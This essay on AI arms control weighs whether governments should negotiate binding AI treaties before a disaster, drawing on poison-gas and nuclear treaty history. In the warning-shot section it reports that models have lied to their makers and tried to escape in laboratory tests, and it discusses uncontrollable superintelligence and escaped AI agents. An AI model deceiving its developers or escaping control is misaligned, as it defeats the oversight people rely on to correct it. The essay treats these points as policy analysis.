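One measure of the pace of AI progress is ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

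That rise took 18 months. Governments signed the Geneva Protocol ten years and two months after the attack at Ypres. If an AI disaster had happened in May 2025, governments moving at that pace would sign a treaty in July 2035. AI went from failing almost every puzzle on the test to solving almost all of them in the first 15% of that wait. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came faster, but its lag was still more than six times as long as the rise in scores.

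The comparison shows that AI could change greatly while states negotiate a treaty. Suppose negotiators had decided in May 2025 to regulate only models that scored above 50% on this test, because no model then came close. Within 18 months the rule would have covered the leading models, and the test would have been almost useless for telling later models apart.

The rise in test scores shows much less about danger. A model that solves puzzles well is not necessarily able or inclined to hurt anyone, and a weaker model could do great damage if someone connected it to the wrong equipment. Nor can anyone extrapolate from the scores, because they are already close to the test's maximum of 100%. Scores on other tests have risen at different speeds, and choosing a slower one would make the comparison less dramatic.

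The comparison is also less relevant to treaties that limit chips or training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals that treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium because chips are a physical ingredient that governments can track. A treaty that capped the number of chips used to train a model would aim to slow the rise in test scores, and it would not need a new definition each time a score rose. Negotiators would still have to revise the cap as engineers learned to do more with the same chips, but could do so on a schedule.

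Wording also affects how long a treaty stays relevant. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, because it defines a weapon by its purpose. A rule that people must make every decision to use nuclear weapons would likewise apply to any AI model, however capable. The pace of AI is therefore a strong reason to avoid writing rules around today's models, but it gives less reason to think that every treaty would be obsolete by the time it took effect.

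### Rules that miss their target

Critics of early rules can point to the 1899 declaration on gas, which covered only shells and so did not apply to the chlorine cylinders used at Ypres. An AI treaty could have a similar gap if negotiators banned a training method that developers later abandoned, or concentrated on chatbots just as companies turned to agents.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024, International Affairs) make an argument close to this objection. They think competition between states, badly functioning international institutions and disagreement over priorities make substantial cooperation on AI difficult. They would rather strengthen and better coordinate the loose set of institutions that already deal with AI, partly because a fast-changing technology needs flexible governance. This is a reason to avoid relying entirely on one grand treaty, but it doesn't justify doing nothing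 until a disaster happens. Stronger institutions would probably help after a disaster as well.

One reply is that a rule can be precise about the outcome and leave the technology open, as the laser protocol was when it banned lasers designed to blind. Another is that delay can also make rules miss their target. Once armies and companies have built their plans around a system, their governments will want exemptions for it, which is why the United States spent years defending herbicides and tear gas. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices become "tomorrow's constraints".

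Neither reply solves the problem. Outcomes are harder to inspect than equipment, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention needs lists of chemicals as well as its broad definition. Nobody has yet written such a list for AI that governments accept.

### Harms that people dispute

Everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to a city. The Inquirer column *AI's greatest risk* contrasts measurable nuclear dangers, such as blast and fallout, with AI, where countries compete over what counts as a risk. A government that fears losing control of its AI will want different rules from one that fears falling behind a rival, and each benefits if its own definition of risk is adopted.

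*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) makes the same objection in more practical terms. In August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria, which led to calls for an international agreement on AI and germ weapons. Lewis considers such calls disconnected from reality. The main powers would first have to see the same threat and agree that they need to deal with it, and Lewis finds neither China nor Russia willing to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. China appears to think it can manage the dangers without pausing development. It might also enter talks mainly to slow the Americans down, since in past negotiations it proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

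Lewis wrote this about three weeks before the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI, so his view of China's unwillingness may already be too pessimistic. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* is more hopeful, arguing that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get the two governments to negotiate. It cites a proposal for a global compact on extreme AI risks that would begin with shared definitions and minimum safeguards instead of heavy regulation. Starting there is sensible if definitions are what governments disagree about, though rivals could argue over them for as long as delegates in Geneva argued over autonomous weapons.

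Obvious harm has not reliably led governments to agree on weapons. They banned the use of poison gas while experts still disputed how bad it was, but failed to agree on rules for the atomic bomb even though nobody disputed what it had done. Agreement on how bad a weapon is seems to help governments reach a treaty less than agreement on who would lose by giving it up.

Still, critics are right that early rules are harder to agree on when the harm is disputed. The Red Cross spent two years holding expert meetings to establish what laser blindness was like before most governments would listen. Anyone who wants early rules for AI has to do similar work on dangers that are more varied and, in the worst cases, hypothetical.

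### How far the nuclear comparison reaches

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. People have used these analogies to justify opposite policies. Some propose an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency or look for lessons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, to acquire advanced AI first. In February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

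Gibbons thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. But a missile kills directly and within the hour, while any damage from a model comes later, through whoever misuses it. Releasing a powerful tool to the public also has no nuclear equivalent.

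Governments owned the gas shells and bombs that the earlier treaties covered, so a government that signed was promising to restrain itself. With AI, a government would be promising to restrain private companies, and might need new domestic laws to do so. That could make the delay longer than it was for gas. But governments can also regulate companies without a treaty, which is why Chesterman and Hall call AI primarily a public-private problem. The EU, for example, passed the AI Act before any disaster. The wait for any binding rule, as opposed to one that binds rival states, may therefore be shorter than the delays in arms control suggest.

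Gibbons does not recommend waiting. She wants to create time for the American government to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, people disagree about its risks, and its future course is uncertain. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the literature doesn't depend on the two technologies being similar. Researchers also use nuclear history to describe rivalry more precisely, to learn what is unlikely to work, and to make radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. Discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a useful lesson.

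This is a fair defence, though the sample is biased towards it. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, which probably excluded some writers who think the analogy is useless.

The argument against waiting assumes that governments are about as slow to agree binding rules now as they were with gas and the bomb, and the 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons suggest that they are. AI doesn't have to resemble a bomb for the argument to hold. The comparison is much weaker as a way to predict exact delays, so the ten years for gas and 23 for the bomb are not a reason to expect an AI treaty that long after a disaster.

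### Whether a useful warning shot would come

People who expect to wait for a disaster usually imagine one that is bad enough to shock governments but leaves them time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that anyone should count on it. They set out their reasons on the book's website, in *Will there be warning shots?*

One reason not to wait is that the warning signs may arrive too gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2010 some people thought the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people paid little attention. Each behavior first appeared in its least worrying form, in an artificial setting and only some of the time. When a slightly more serious version appears the next year, people are already used to it.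 Yudkowsky and Soares also see no reason why AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence should do a tenth of the damage. They think there may be no stage at which AI is alarming enough to convince everyone and still weak enough to stop.

They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from any disaster that happens. A superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond, so a survivable disaster would almost certainly involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the real danger was bad people and the world needed better AI to defend itself. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

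Their third reason is that AI accidents are harder to learn from. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers can retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, but they cannot diagnose the cause in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 to show how little a shock can achieve. Some biosecurity experts had long worried about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. The pandemic killed millions of people, and scientists still dispute whether it began with a leak. The possibility of a leak alone might have been enough to end the riskiest research, which few scientists do, but as of August 2025 it continued around the world with little restriction. The subject had also become more politically divisive, so reform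 may now be harder.

Poison gas and the atomic bomb are stronger examples of this than COVID-19. Each disaster showed governments that the weapon worked, and rivals hurried to make their own. An AI attack that crippled an enemy's power grid might frighten governments everywhere, and many would first want the same AI for themselves. They could also blame the attacker and barely mention the technology, especially if the attack came during a war.

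But Yudkowsky and Soares may overstate how indifferent people are. They wrote about a collective shrug in August 2025, before the European Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI over the 2026 incidents. The questioning has produced no new rule, but it is more than a shrug. Their own example of the September 11 attacks also shows that a shock can lead to drastic action. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little connection to the attacks, and they used the attacks to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that prepared politicians could similarly turn a minor AI disaster into a ban on superintelligence. But prepared people can also push through a bad policy, and after an AI disaster the best-prepared group might well be one that wants to race to build more powerful AI.

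### Leaders who fear for themselves

A more optimistic argument is that states do not need a disaster to agree binding rules. Most earlier dangers threatened people other than politicians, so politicians could wait until public outrage forced them to act. A superintelligent AI beyond anyone's control would threaten presidents and generals as much as everyone else. If they understood this, they would treat it like a likely war with a rival power. On this view, the problem is that leaders are not paying attention or have not understood the danger, and people can fix both without anyone dying.

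The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for agreeing rules before a disaster. Governments understood what the bomb could do before anyone had detonated one, and in 1946 both superpowers said they wanted to abolish it. The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence, because a hotline and a test ban followed within a year although nobody had fired a nuclear weapon during it. Lewis credits the crisis with inspiring a generation of agreements, since the leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War and feared another. This overstates its effect, as talks on the test ban were already under way, but the crisis does suggest that fear of a disaster can sometimes lead states to reach agreements before one happens.

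After a disaster, leaders might fear their rivals more than the technology. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Stalin responded by hurrying to build his own, and American officials counted on theirs to offset the large Soviet army. A president who fears Chinese AI more than uncontrolled AI similarly has a reason to speed up development. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They consider a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

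Argument alone is also unlikely to frighten leaders in time. Many people change their minds only after something vivid has happened, and forecasts are seldom vivid. Some campaigners hope that detailed scenarios and films can substitute for real events. The Red Cross tried something similar in its campaign against laser weapons, but it invoked real victims of gas, just as AI campaigners invoke Hiroshima.

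### Preparing for a crisis that nobody wants

A third group expects a crisis to be necessary and wants draft rules ready for it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rivalry, weak institutions and the power of private companies have made cooperation on AI almost impossible. They think a lasting system may emerge only when doing nothing is clearly more damaging politically than coordinating. The crisis could be a financial market frozen by a chain of AI failures, an autonomous weapon that crosses a red line and provokes a deadly response, or a failure that reveals how little control people had over a model.

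They advise drafting treaties and emergency procedures now. Governments could settle enforcement, the sharing of costs and limits on sovereignty later, when they approve a treaty and bring it into force. Some arrangements would not need a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, already has procedures for crises, and governments could extend them to shocks caused by AI. The paper compares earlier emergencies, including the improvised response to COVID-19 and the more networked response to WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017.

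The quick treaties after Chernobyl are the best precedent for drafting rules before a disaster, because experts could start from the IAEA's existing guidelines. The delegates in Geneva in 1925 likewise already had Root's text on gas.

Deferring enforcement is a riskier suggestion. It would make drafting easier, but governments have argued longest about enforcement and inspection. Baruch and Gromyko both proposed to get rid of atomic weapons, and their talks failed largely over how to control and enforce a ban. A draft that leaves these matters out may therefore save little time. It could still be useful for modest duties, such as warning other countries about an escaped AI agent, because those require hardly any enforcement.

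Some researchers have gone further and drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on germ and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol as precedents. The speaker adds that governments have done such things only "to some extent" and that the proposal is not a normal one. That caution is right, because none of those treaties stopped the world's leading companies from making their most valuable product.

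People who would prepare now also disagree about who should do it. Lewis thinks every additional participant makes agreement harder, and that the United Nations is the wrong place to begin. Chesterman and Hall want the UN involved because every country has a seat there, but they would let a coalition of willing countries start without the United States and China. The IAEA Statute, which 12 countries drafted and 70 signed, suggests a compromise. A coalition can fail to bring in the most powerful countries, as the Mine Ban Treaty did when those with the largest armies stayed out. An AI agency without the United States and China, which build the most advanced models, could set standards and train regulators, but it couldn't limit the models that worry people most.

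### Whether starting early works

The long lags after Ypres and Hiroshima are a reason not to wait for a disaster, but they do not show that governments would have finished sooner by starting sooner. Efforts that began before a disaster have also failed or moved slowly. The 1899 bans on gas shells and balloon bombs both failed, Sweden needed 22 years to get the protocol on blinding lasers, and the talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty after 13 years.

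Scientists who tried to act before the bomb existed did no better. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret and warned politicians about the danger. Katja Grace, in a 2015 study that Hatz summarises, found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Toby Ord's study of the same period suggests that it would be dangerous to leave AI safety until the last moment. Soviet spies got through the security around the American bomb project, and Ord concludes that rival AI teams would also stay close behind the leading team, which would then have very little time for safety work.

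How much time an early start saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a treaty needs 10 years of work and a disaster happens five years from now. If governments wait for the disaster, they will finish 15 years from now. If they start today and work steadily, they will finish in 10, which saves five years. But perhaps they will make real concessions only after a disaster, and can complete just one year's worth of work before then. They would then finish in 14 years, which saves only one.

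Before the politics were favourable, governments seeking treaties on gas and nuclear weapons could write definitions, test inspection methods and train staff, but they could not replace the Soviet leadership. The 1983 demonstration at Tooele was an attempt at such preparation. For AI, the equivalent would include ways to check how many chips a data centre contains or what a company has trained on them without exposing its secrets. These methods would be useful whether a treaty followed a disaster, a change of government or a slow shift in opinion. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* accepts that Russia and China will probably refuse in the short run, but cites the decades that nuclear stability took as a reason to begin anyway.

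Some people think humanity could not recover from the worst AI disaster, so they favor an early treaty even if it would probably fail. For them, a treaty with a one in ten chance of preventing such a disaster is worth more than an excellent treaty that could only follow it. This argument depends almost entirely on how likely such a disaster is, which cannot be estimated from the history of arms control.

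Starting early can also do harm if the resulting treaty looks stronger than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for more than a decade before Western governments learned the size of the Soviet programme. A weak AI treaty could likewise let ministers believe they had dealt with the problem, and a government that was cheating could cite the treaty in its defence. Negotiators could reduce that risk by starting with duties that other states can check, such as reporting serious incidents, and by setting a date to review the rest.
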